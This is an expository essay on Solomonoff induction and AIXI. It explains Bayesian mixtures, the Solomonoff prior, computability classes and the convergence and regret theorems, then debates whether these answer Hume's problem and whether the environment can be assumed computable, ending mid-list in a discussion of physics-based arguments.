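# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the assumption that the environment is computable

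## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the notion of computability

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Given a sequence of data, it predicts what comes next by averaging over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on those that shorter programs express. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in the early 2000s, is an idealised agent that chooses its actions using the same kind of average. No computer can run either exactly. Researchers study them as ideals against which to compare methods that computers can run.

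*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) suggests that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. But *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) concludes from the same mathematics that no universal method of prediction exists. Much of the dispute concerns computability, or what a program can and cannot calculate. Computability limits both which hypotheses enter the average and who or what could calculate it.

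### Predicting the next bit

The data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and the task is to predict the next bit from the bits so far. Bits can encode any finite alphabet, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every problem of induction, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, can be restated as predicting how a sequence continues.

A predictor is a rule that takes the string so far and returns a probability for each possible next bit. A probability measure on sequences looks at the whole future at once: it assigns to every finite string $x$ the probability $\mu(x)$ that the data begin with $x$. It has to satisfy two conditions. The empty string gets probability 1, and the probability of a string splits exactly between its two continuations:

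$$\mu(x0) + \mu(x1) = \mu(x).$$

For a fair coin, every string of length $t$ gets $2^{-t}$.

A measure yields a predictor by conditioning, which means dividing the probability of the longer string by the probability of the part already observed: $\mu(b \mid x) = \mu(xb)/\mu(x)$, where $b$ is the next bit. Going the other way, multiplying a predictor's successive probabilities along a string recovers a measure. So a predictor and a measure are close to being the same object in two notations. (They come apart only where a measure gives probability zero to something that then happens, since the division fails there.)

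Now suppose a forecaster does not know which measure describes the data. The Bayesian answer is to list candidates $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$, give each a positive weight $w_i$ so that the weights add up to at most 1, and form the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

Conditioning the mixture on the data shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted the data well. After the string $x$, candidate $i$ has the posterior weight $w_i\,\mu_i(x)/\xi(x)$, and the mixture's next prediction is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by these posteriors.

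This example has three candidates. The first assigns probability 1 to every bit being 1 and starts with weight 1/2. The second is a fair coin, and the third is a coin that lands on 1 with probability 3/4. Both coins start with weight 1/4. The observed bits are 1, 1, 1, 0.

| Bits so far | Weight: all ones | Weight: fair coin | Weight: 3/4 coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
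| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.865 |
| 11 | 0.711 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.906 |
| 111 | 0.785 | 0.049 | 0.166 | 0.934 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0.372 | 0.628 | 0.657 |

The first row's prediction is $\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34 = 0.8125$. Each 1 shifts weight towards the all-ones candidate, which assigns it probability 1, until the mixture gives a 0 only about a 7% chance. When a 0 arrives, the all-ones candidate's weight falls to zero and stays there, because it assigned that string probability zero. The two coins then share the weight in proportion to the probability each assigns to the whole string.

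The mixture gives the full string 1110 a probability of 43/1024. The 3/4 coin gives it 27/256 and has a starting weight of 1/4, so it contributes 27/1024 to the mixture's probability. The total cannot be less than this because it is a sum of nonnegative terms that includes 27/1024. This is an example of dominance, the property that a mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each of its components gives it. The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction relies on this elementary property.

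### Which hypotheses, and with what weights

Any mixture makes assumptions through its list of candidates and their weights. The arithmetic did not determine which three candidates the forecaster picked. If the data had alternated between 0 and 1, all three would have predicted poorly, and conditioning on more data would not have added a fourth.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent decades, from the 1940s on, trying to derive weights from logic alone. He defined the "degree of confirmation" that evidence lends to a hypothesis as a ratio of two prior probabilities, which is conditioning again. He wanted to base the priors on symmetries of the language used to describe the data. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he proposed a function that, for bits, amounts to Laplace's old rule of succession: after $t$ bits of which $n$ were 1s, the next bit is 1 with probability $(n+1)/(t+2)$.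 After 1110 that gives 4/6, close to the toy mixture's 0.657. But the rule uses only the counts, not the order, so on the sequence 01010101… its predictions stay near one half forever.

In 1963, Hilary Putnam criticized Carnap's inductive logic, arguing that an adequate inductive method should eventually detect any computable pattern, such as a sequence with 1s at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Sterkenburg's *Universal Prediction* (2018) follows this exchange in detail and treats the emphasis on computability as what Putnam and Solomonoff share and what separates them from Carnap.

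Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950 and, according to the obituary essay *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, exchanged views there with Carnap about inductive inference. The Carnap archive in Pittsburgh holds four pages of technical notes from March 1951 with Solomonoff's name as their title, but Sterkenburg found no sign that Carnap ever read Solomonoff's later work. Solomonoff liked the idea of going straight from data to probabilities without an explicit theory, but it bothered him that Carnap's probabilities depended so heavily on the choice of language.

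Solomonoff's 1964 paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference*, based prior probabilities on a universal computer, where Carnap had based them on a language. A description of a string is an input that makes the computer print the string. The shorter and more numerous a string's descriptions, the higher its prior probability. The paper also contained several other models, including a mixture over all the probability measures that a program can calculate. Solomonoff noted that no program can calculate the mixture itself.

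### What a machine can calculate

Making this exact requires a definition of "program", and the standard one comes from Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Turing modelled a person who works with pen and paper and follows fixed instructions without thinking. In the model, the paper is a tape of squares, each holding one of finitely many symbols, and the worker is always in one of finitely many states. For a given state and the symbol being read, an instruction specifies whether to write a particular symbol or move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine's input is whatever is on the tape at the start. If the machine reaches its halting state, the tape then holds the output. It may instead get stuck or run forever.

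Each Turing machine corresponds to one algorithm. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine, given that machine's description and input, much as a general-purpose computer runs any software. Most logicians accept the Church-Turing thesis that Turing machines can carry out every procedure a person could follow mechanically. The thesis covers only such procedures, so it leaves open whether everything that happens in nature is computable.

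Turing also proved that no machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program, whether it will halt. Running a program settles the question only if it halts, because a program still running after a billion steps might halt on the next step or never. This limit leads to a useful grading of functions by how closely a program can approximate their values.

A function is computable if a program can calculate its value on any input to any desired precision. The fair-coin measure is computable because a program can count the $t$ bits of the input and return $2^{-t}$.

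A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, with no way to know how close the approximation is. Let $h(p)$ be 1 if program $p$ halts and 0 if it does not. Start with the guess 0, run $p$ step by step, and raise the guess to 1 if $p$ halts. The guesses never fall, and they end up right for every $p$, but a guess of 0 never becomes certain. (For any single program the answer is a fixed number that some trivial program prints. The difficulty lies in finding one procedure that works for all of them.)

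A function is limit-computable if some program can produce successive guesses that converge to its value. The guesses may go up or down, and there may be no sign that they have settled. For two programs $p$ and $q$, consider the function $h(p) - h(q)$. The guess starts at 0, might drop to −1 when $q$ halts, and might return to 0 much later when $p$ halts. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares such a procedure to an anytime algorithm: one can stop it at any time and take a preliminary answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, though nobody knows how long that is. If a function is not limit-computable, no ordinary Turing machine can produce guesses that converge to its values.

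### Computable sequences and computable measures

The word "computable" applies both to sequences and to measures, and confusing the two makes the theory look much more restrictive than it is.

An infinite sequence is computable if a program, given a position, returns the bit at that position. The binary digits of π form a computable sequence. A measure on sequences is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any finite string to any precision. For every computable sequence, the measure that puts probability 1 on that sequence is computable. Not every computable measure has this form, since the fair-coin measure is computable but gives every individual sequence probability 0.

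The coin's measure is very easy to compute, but with probability 1 the infinite sequence of heads and tails that the coin produces is one that no program can output. Any particular infinite sequence has probability zero, because its first $t$ bits have probability $2^{-t}$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. Programs can be listed by length, so there are only countably many of them, and therefore only countably many computable sequences. A countable collection of events of probability zero has total probability zero, so the probability that the coin produces any computable sequence is zero.

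The computability assumption in this field is that a computable measure generates the data. The data can still be random, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. The assumption rules out cases like a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, and Sterkenburg points out that most biases are uncomputable, since there are uncountably many between 0 and 1. It also rules out some deterministic sequences, such as the one whose $n$th bit records whether the $n$th program halts.

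### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's preference for short descriptions needs a measure of length. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print $x$ and stop. The usual definition requires programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. Most strings can't be compressed much, because there are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand therefore has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov reached the same notion independently in 1965 while trying to define what makes a finite string random.

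The first form of the Solomonoff prior comes from feeding coin flips to a machine. The machine has to be of the kind that theorists call monotone: it reads its input bit by bit, writes its output bit by bit, and never erases what it has written. Let $U$ be a universal machine of this kind. The prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output of $U$ begins with $x$ when its input is random bits. A given program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

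$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$, those that make the output begin with $x$ when no shorter initial piece of the same program already does. If a string had just three minimal programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, its prior probability would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. On a real universal machine the list is infinite. Short programs dominate the sum, but every program counts.

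$M$ is lower semicomputable. One can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time a program $p$ prints $x$. The running total rises toward $M(x)$, but there is no general way to compute how much remains to be added.

$M$ is also not strictly a probability measure. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, because they stop or fall into an endless loop. These programs contribute to $M(x)$ but not to $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so $M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x)$. A function that satisfies the conditions on a measure with "at most" in place of "equals" is called a semimeasure. Around 1970, Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin gave Solomonoff's somewhat loose presentation a rigorous basis, partly in a joint paper with Alexander Zvonkin. Levin showed that monotone machines fed with coin flips produce exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. This class contains all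 the computable measures as well as other functions. Theorists accept the extra members because a program can list the whole class, whereas no program can list exactly the computable measures.

With such a list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ in hand, the second form of the prior is a Bayesian mixture of the same design as the toy example:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

The weights are positive, sum to at most 1, and must be lower semicomputable. The usual choice, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also adopts, is $w_i = 2^{-K(i)}$, so a hypothesis gets more weight if a shorter program can output its index $i$ in the list.

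One form sums over deterministic programs and the other averages hypotheses that may involve chance, but the sum also covers those hypotheses. For example, a short prefix, say $c$ bits long, makes $U$ copy the rest of its input to its output. Followed by any string $x$ of length $t$, it prints $x$, so it adds $2^{-c-t}$ to $M(x)$. This is the fair coin's probability for $x$, $2^{-t}$, multiplied by a weight of $2^{-c}$. The sum over programs therefore includes the coin hypothesis, with the randomness coming from the input.

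Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, used this observation to prove that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors. Every program for a universal machine splits into a code that names a machine $T_i$ and an input for $T_i$. Grouping the sum over programs by code gives a mixture over all monotone machines, in which $T_i$ has weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its code. By Levin's result, this is a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Wood and colleagues proved the converse by starting from a mixture and building a universal machine whose codes add up to the required weights. The equivalence holds for every string except the empty one. Theorists previously knew only that the two forms agree up to a constant factor, and that weaker statement is still the correct one when the machine and the weights $2^{-K(i)}$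 are fixed separately.

Both forms of the Solomonoff prior $M$ have the mixture's dominance property. For every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\rho$, and in particular for every computable measure, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x)$ up to a constant factor, where $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$. The three-candidate forecaster had the same guarantee, but only for its three hypotheses.

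The Solomonoff predictor conditions this prior on the data so far, $x$, and gives the next bit $b$ the probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. A program can approximate both the numerator and the denominator from below, but the estimated quotient can rise or fall as the two estimates improve. These quotients still converge to the true value, so the predictor is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter proved that it is not lower semicomputable, even though the prior is.

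### From prediction to action

AIXI extends the Solomonoff predictor to choosing actions. In the setting of Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, at each step an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that the agent is to accumulate over its lifetime. If the probabilities of the environment's responses to actions were known, decision theory would define the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward. Since they are unknown, AIXI replaces them with a Solomonoff mixture over environments, each of which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. Hutter describes the result as a theory without adjustable parameters whose only assumption about the environment is that its responses come from a computable distribution.

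## What the convergence theorem proves and what it assumes

Every guarantee about the Solomonoff predictor's accuracy starts from dominance, the inequality $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Dominance limits how much worse the mixture can predict than any of its hypotheses, on every possible sequence of data. Averaging this limit over the data that one hypothesis would generate gives the convergence theorem. The two results rely on computability in different ways, which matters for the claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction.

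### From dominance to regret

The usual way to compare predictors here is by their log loss. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that then occurred, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for a correct prediction made with certainty. Over a whole string $x$, the losses of a measure $\mu$ add up to $-\log_2\mu(x)$.

The mixture's regret against hypothesis $i$ is the difference between their total losses, and dominance limits it:

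$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \mu_i(x) = \log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{w_i\,\mu_i(x)} = -\log_2 w_i.$$

In the earlier example with three candidates, the 3/4 coin has a log loss of 3.245 bits on the string 1110, and the mixture has a log loss of 4.574 bits. The regret is 1.329 bits, which is below the maximum of 2 bits given the coin's starting weight of 1/4.

The bound does not depend on the string or its length. Sterkenburg gives the full proof, which needs no assumption about where the data came from. With the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the regret against a computable measure $\mu$ is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. Ignoring that constant, a measure with a complexity of 100 bits can outperform the mixture by at most 100 bits in total, which over a million predictions averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

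If the sequence is computable, the measure that gives it probability 1 has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. Whenever the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss is at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence is.

### From regret to convergence

Now suppose that $\mu$ generates the data. The average regret over strings of length $n$, with each string weighted by its probability under $\mu$, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The regret is at most $K(\mu)$ bits on every string, so the average is also at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in natural logarithms, which the next step uses.

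This divergence splits into a sum over time, with one term for the expected divergence between the two predictions at each step. Pinsker's inequality then gives a lower limit on each term: for a single bit, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$, we get

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \tfrac12\,K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

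Solomonoff published a bound of this kind in 1978. Rathmanner and Hutter state it without the factor of one half because they add the squared errors for both possible next bits. These squared errors are equal when the two probabilities sum to one.

For a complexity of 100 bits, the right-hand side is $50 \times 0.693$, or about 35, which bounds the expected total squared error over the whole infinite future. Because this expected total is finite, the total itself is finite with $\mu$-probability 1, so its terms must shrink to zero and the mixture's predictions converge to those of $\mu$. The bound also limits how often large errors can occur. Each error of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most 139. The limit is about 3,500 for errors of 0.1 or more and about 350,000 for errors of 0.01 or more.

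The same argument applies to decisions based on the predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a forecaster who acts on each prediction and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The square root of the mixture's total expected loss differs from the square root of the total expected loss of a forecaster who knows $\mu$ by at most $\sqrt{2K(\mu)\ln 2}$, which is about 11.8 when $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits. If the informed forecaster's expected loss is 10,000, the mixture's is at most about 12,500, or 25 per cent more. If the informed forecaster's expected loss is a million, the mixture's is at most about 1,024,000, or only 2.4 per cent more.

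A stronger form of convergence, which goes back to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, covers every event in the infinite future, such as the event that no 0 ever occurs. Laplace's rule always gives that event probability zero, because after $n$ ones in a row its probability that the next $k$ bits are all ones is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. Someone following the rule therefore gives probability zero to the generalisation that all further ravens are black, however many black ravens they have seen. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the Solomonoff predictor's probability for the same generalisation rises to 1, provided that the observations are generated by a computable measure under which non-black ravens never appear.

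### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the total error but not how late errors can occur. A short program can print a billion ones and then start to alternate between 0 and 1. Its complexity is low, so the bound on the total error is small, but until the first 0 appears, an observer cannot distinguish its output from that of a program that prints ones forever.

The predictor always gives such switches some probability. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after $n$ ones it predicts a 0 with probability $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. Since $K(n)$ is small for numbers with short descriptions, the predictor gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. They defend this as caution about simple numbers, and add that an observer who had lost count would average out these peaks in probability.

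They also show that, after a string $x$ of length $n$, the expected future error is at most $(K(\mu\mid x)+K(n))\ln 2$ plus a constant, where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that may use $x$ as input. (Error here is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions.) Suppose the data repeat one picture whose complexity is a million bits. At the start the bound is on the order of a million. After one copy it is tiny, because the program for $\mu$ can copy the picture from $x$. But the forecaster doesn't know $\mu$, and so can't tell whether the remaining complexity is small or whether the data will change.

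Convergence can also fail on sequences that have probability zero under $\mu$. If a fair coin landed on 1 forever, the Solomonoff predictor would become nearly certain of the next 1 while the coin's true probability stayed at one half. That failure seems harmless, since anyone watching would conclude that the coin was not fair. Sterkenburg notes, though, that one can't just drop the phrase "with probability 1" from the theorem. The stronger claim that the mixture converges on every sequence where some predictor in its pool converges is false for mixtures in general. The regret bound still holds on those sequences.

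The bound on total expected squared error grows with $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest program for the source. Each squared error is at most 1, so a bound of 35 does not constrain the first 35 predictions. If the shortest program were a trillion bits long, the bound would not constrain the first several hundred billion.

### Reliability and optimality

The convergence theorem fits what Sterkenburg calls reliability. On this reading, the hypotheses are possible sources of the data, one of them is the true source, and the mixture is a good predictor because its predictions converge to those of that source. Computability is then a restriction on the world, and the theorem as stated doesn't apply if the source is a measure that no program can calculate.

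The regret bound supports a different reading. Each measure yields a predictor, so the hypotheses can be treated as a pool of predictors, none of which need be true. The mixture is optimal in the sense that no predictor in the pool ever outperforms it by more than a fixed amount, whatever the data. On this reading, computability restricts only the predictors in the pool, and the data can come from any environment.

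Sterkenburg finds the second restriction, that prediction methods be computable, much easier to defend. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are." The Church-Turing thesis implies that a prediction method is computable if it is a set of explicit instructions, but the defence also needs the premise that all prediction methods are of this kind. During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus named Paul "predicted" winners by moving to one of two food containers, and in *Universal Prediction* Sterkenburg asks whether Paul counts as a computable prediction method. Excluding methods that consult a physical process would again require a claim about what nature can do.

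The optimality reading is weaker, because a predictor can have low regret and still suffer heavy losses if its rivals do too. This reading also faces a difficulty, discussed in a later section, because the mixture over all computable predictors is not itself computable and so is not in the class of methods among which it is supposed to be the best.

The convergence theorem also has a subjective reading. Someone who is certain that $\mu$ describes the data must be equally certain that the mixture's predictions will come to agree with their own. This holds even if they are wrong about the source. Sterkenburg mentions this reading but does not pursue it, partly because it is hard to make sense of for semimeasures.

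### Does this solve Hume's problem?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we have no good reason to expect the future to resemble the past. We can't prove it by logic, since there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing. We can't argue for it from experience either. To say that the past will continue to be a good guide because it has been one so far assumes what needs to be justified. Hume's problem applies to bit prediction, since for any given predictor there could be a source that always emits whichever bit the predictor considered less likely.

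Rathmanner and Hutter think that Solomonoff's theory largely meets the challenge. They accept that no inductive conclusion can be certain, but argue that a theory of induction only needs to assign sensible degrees of belief. They also argue that the class of computable measures contains essentially any conceivable natural environment (a claim examined in the next section). They say that their bound on future errors accounts for Hume's principle of the uniformity of nature without assuming it. If the future resembles the past, $K(\mu\mid x)$ is small and few errors remain; otherwise the bound is weak.

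This is correct as mathematics, but I think it answers a different question from Hume's. He asked what entitles us to expect the future to resemble the past. The bound describes how well the predictor will do if the future does resemble the past, and how badly it may do otherwise.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, instead try to derive the method from four demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent sees a sequence bit by bit. The first demand, computability, is that the agent must choose a program for a given universal machine and use the program's output as its prediction.

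The second demand, rationality, concerns bets whose payoffs depend on which program really produces the sequence. An agent that would accept two bets must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of them. It must accept a bet that can't lose, and it must not refuse a sure gain. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such an agent behaves as if it had given each program a weight and judged bets by their weighted average payoff. (The proof assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero along the list of programs.)

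Indifference sets the starting weights only once someone has chosen a code. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A binary code that first separates vegetables from fruit, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one symbol for each item gives each a probability of 1/3. Sunehag and Hutter use the universal machine as the code, which gives the Solomonoff prior. The last requirement, time consistency, is that the agent should not change its prediction merely because part of it has come true, so the agent must update by conditioning.

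Sunehag and Hutter point out that dropping any of the four principles leaves the procedure incompletely specified. Without rationality, for instance, an agent could choose the same short program every time. Their set-up, however, assumes from the start that a program on the reference machine generates the sequence. The derivation shows how an agent that accepts this assumption should weigh the programs and learn from data, but gives no reason to accept it. They concede that the assumption looks restrictive, and reply that the two forms of the Solomonoff prior are equivalent. This equivalence allows for random sources, but only lower semicomputable ones.

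The philosopher Colin Howson held that some such assumption is unavoidable. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), which Sterkenburg quotes, he argued that every inductive argument contains a circularity, and that in a Bayesian argument it is in the prior probabilities, which favour in advance the kinds of resemblance between past and future that the reasoner hopes to find. On this view, the merit of the Bayesian method is that it shows exactly where the assumption is. Howson also rejected the idea that only computable hypotheses deserve discussion, since ordinary mathematics routinely deals with uncountable sets of hypotheses.

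His point applies to two assumptions in Solomonoff's mixture, the restriction to a countable class of hypotheses and the choice of weights. The first is weak by the standards of statistics, because the class includes every hypothesis whose probabilities anyone could calculate. The second matters because, after any finite string, some computable measures favour a 1 and others favour a 0, and the convergence theorem holds for any positive weights. A forecaster who gave most of the initial weight to "ones until step one billion, then zeros" would also converge on the truth eventually. Computability alone therefore gives no reason to expect another 1 tomorrow, and that prediction depends on the weights.

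The no-free-lunch theorems are machine learning's version of this lesson. They state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. For bits, that average amounts to assuming a fair coin. Half of all continuations have a 0 next and half have a 1, so every way of guessing is right half the time. Rathmanner and Hutter call this assumption absurd for a world as structured as ours. This is a persuasive objection to the uniform average, since nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks every colour is equally likely for the next one.

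But Sterkenburg draws a lesson that doesn't depend on the average. Any learning method that people can run succeeds in some possible circumstances and fails in others, so it has to rely on assumptions about which ones hold. He adds that the precise theorems depend on the learning problem and on what counts as success, and that sufficiently weak standards do allow a free lunch. The evidence that the world has structure comes from past observation, so relying on it leads back to Hume's circle. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves report this complaint against the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's proposal to assume that a hypothesis which fits enough training examples will fit new ones.

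On the reliability reading, then, Hume's problem remains. Solomonoff's theory replaces a vague belief in the uniformity of nature with a precise and much weaker condition, and proves what follows from it. That is an achievement, but the condition still needs a justification that the theory doesn't provide.

### Success whenever success is possible

The optimality reading has a better chance of answering Hume because the regret bound requires no belief about the source. Hans Reichenbach tried a defence of this type in the 1930s, granting that induction might fail but arguing that it would succeed if any method could. He compared the inductive reasoner to a blind man lost in the mountains who feels for a path with his stick and follows it, even though it may lead over a cliff, because it is his only chance of getting out.

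Reichenbach's method was the "straight rule", which takes the frequencies observed so far as the probabilities for the next observation. If the frequency of 1s approaches a limit, the rule finds it. If there is no limit, he argued, no method could find one. As Sterkenburg explains, critics objected that infinitely many other rules also find the limit when it exists, and that a sequence without a limiting frequency may still be predictable. For example, in the sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the proportion of 1s swings between roughly one third and two thirds forever, but a short program predicts every bit.

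Reichenbach replied that a method that predicted such a sequence well would build up a high frequency of successes, and the straight rule would then recommend trusting that method. He never made the idea precise, and it is hard to see how one rule could work both on the data and on the record of other methods. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this difficulty by working only with the other methods, shifting weight towards those that have predicted well. The regret bound holds for every possible sequence, including the sequence of doubling blocks, so it requires no assumption about the future.

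Gerhard Schurz's *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) develops a similar defence, called meta-induction. According to Sterkenburg, its central results come from prediction with expert advice, the branch of learning theory that studies regret bounds of this kind. Schurz's forecaster observes the predictions of other methods and favours those with the best record. With a finite pool of methods and a suitable loss function, its long-run average loss on any sequence is no greater than that of the best method in the pool. Schurz then argues that ordinary inductive methods have so far done better than their rivals, so the forecaster has reason to follow them. He argues that this isn't circular, because the justification for following past success comes from the optimality theorem and not from past success.

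The main difference from Solomonoff induction is that Schurz's guarantee covers only the methods his forecaster can observe, while Solomonoff's covers every computable predictor, including those nobody has thought of yet. Schurz's forecaster can calculate its predictions once it has those of the other methods, but no program can calculate Solomonoff's.

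## Whether the environment can be assumed computable

The convergence theorem applies only if a computable measure generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this condition. Their only restriction on a Bayesian's hypothesis class is that it must contain the true environment. They think Solomonoff's class meets this restriction, citing the Church-Turing thesis and the known laws of physics. But people mean at least four different things when they say that the world is computable, and the theorem requires only one of them.

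### Four claims about computability

The Church-Turing thesis is a claim about human computation. Copeland and Shagrir stress in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that this is what Church and Turing had in mind. In *Physical Uncomputability*, Copeland (2017) calls it faulty reasoning to infer from the thesis that the physical world is computable.

Physical versions of the Church-Turing thesis do make claims about nature. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three in *Physical Computability Theses*. The modest version is that every function computed by a physical computing system is Turing computable. The bold version, based on proposals that David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram published in 1985, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified accuracy, whether or not the system computes anything. The super-bold version adds that a program can answer every question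 about a system's behaviour, including questions about its whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

Turing's student Robin Gandy proved something close to the modest version. He showed that any machine that satisfies four idealised physical principles is equivalent to some Turing machine. Gandy suggested that the principles cover every possible physical computing machine, but Copeland and Shagrir disagree in *Physical computation*.

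A third claim is that the observed data form a computable sequence, and a fourth is that their probabilities come from a computable measure. The convergence theorem requires only the fourth, which is much weaker than the third.

The bold thesis can fail while the theorem's assumption holds. Some philosophers, including Copeland, conclude that the bold thesis would be false if the universe contained a source of truly random bits that could run forever, because an infinite random sequence is uncomputable. But the source's probabilities could still be those of a fair coin, which are computable, as the theorem assumes.

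The bold thesis can also hold while the assumption fails. Consider a system that starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step, and drops the whole-number part. Before each doubling, it records a 1 if the number is at least 1/2 and a 0 otherwise. Given enough digits of the starting number, a program can simulate this system for any number of steps. But the record is the binary expansion of the starting number, so if that number is uncomputable, the data are too. The simulator receives the starting number as input, while a predictor has to learn about it from the data. If the starting number is drawn uniformly at random, the record is equivalent to a series of fair coin flips, and the assumption holds again. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the initial conditions, or their distribution, as well as on the laws.

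The theorem doesn't require the super-bold thesis, because the predictor only has to match the probabilities of the next observation. For example, each step of a Turing machine built out of metal would be predictable, even though no program can determine, for every input, whether the machine will halt.

Some quantum materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next one, while others have a continuous range of energies. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can tell from the interactions between neighbouring atoms which kind of material will result. Their proof encodes the halting problem in an infinite family of two-dimensional lattices. Increasingly large samples can look gapless until, at some size, a gap appears, and no general procedure can calculate that size in advance. But a program can calculate the energy levels of any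 finite sample from a finite matrix, provided the entries are computable, so measurements on real samples would still yield computable data.

### The argument from known physics

Rathmanner and Hutter claim that the computable measures cover essentially every natural environment. In support, they first cite the Church-Turing thesis and John von Neumann's offer to build a machine for any task that someone could describe precisely. They admit that von Neumann's remark is not quite correct. The halting problem is a counterexample, because it can be described in a sentence but no machine can solve it. A world governed by precise rules could therefore still be uncomputable.

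Their better argument is that every physical system we know of is computable. Müller (2017), in *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental*, states this in a form that suits the convergence theorem. His thesis is that there is an algorithm that takes a description of any experiment and returns the probabilities of its outcomes, though it need not predict the outcomes themselves. Müller says that the laws of physics, at least in the approximate form in which we know them, seem to be computable in this sense. He infers that wherever physics gives a definite probability, Solomonoff induction will agree with it after many observations.

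This is good evidence for the assumption, but does not fully establish it. The algorithm needs a description of the experiment, while the Solomonoff predictor must also predict the experimental set-ups, because they are part of its data stream. The whole stream has computable probabilities only if the circumstances that lead to each experiment have them too.

The known laws are also incomplete. In 1986 the physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle asked whether programs can calculate the measurable numbers that a physical theory predicts, and found signs that no program can do so for one approach to quantum gravity. That approach adds up contributions from all possible shapes of four-dimensional space, and no program can decide in general whether two descriptions give the same shape. This is the most direct challenge to computable probabilities, although nobody knows whether the approach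 describes nature. Copeland and Shagrir quote Geroch and Hartle's view that theories with uncomputable predictions should trouble physicists no more than unsolvable problems trouble mathematicians.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, makes a much stronger claim, that physics has proved the convergence theorem universally applicable. He gives four reasons:

- A finite list of complex numbers describes the quantum state of a finite system, and the state evolves deterministically between measurements.
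- A universal quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer.
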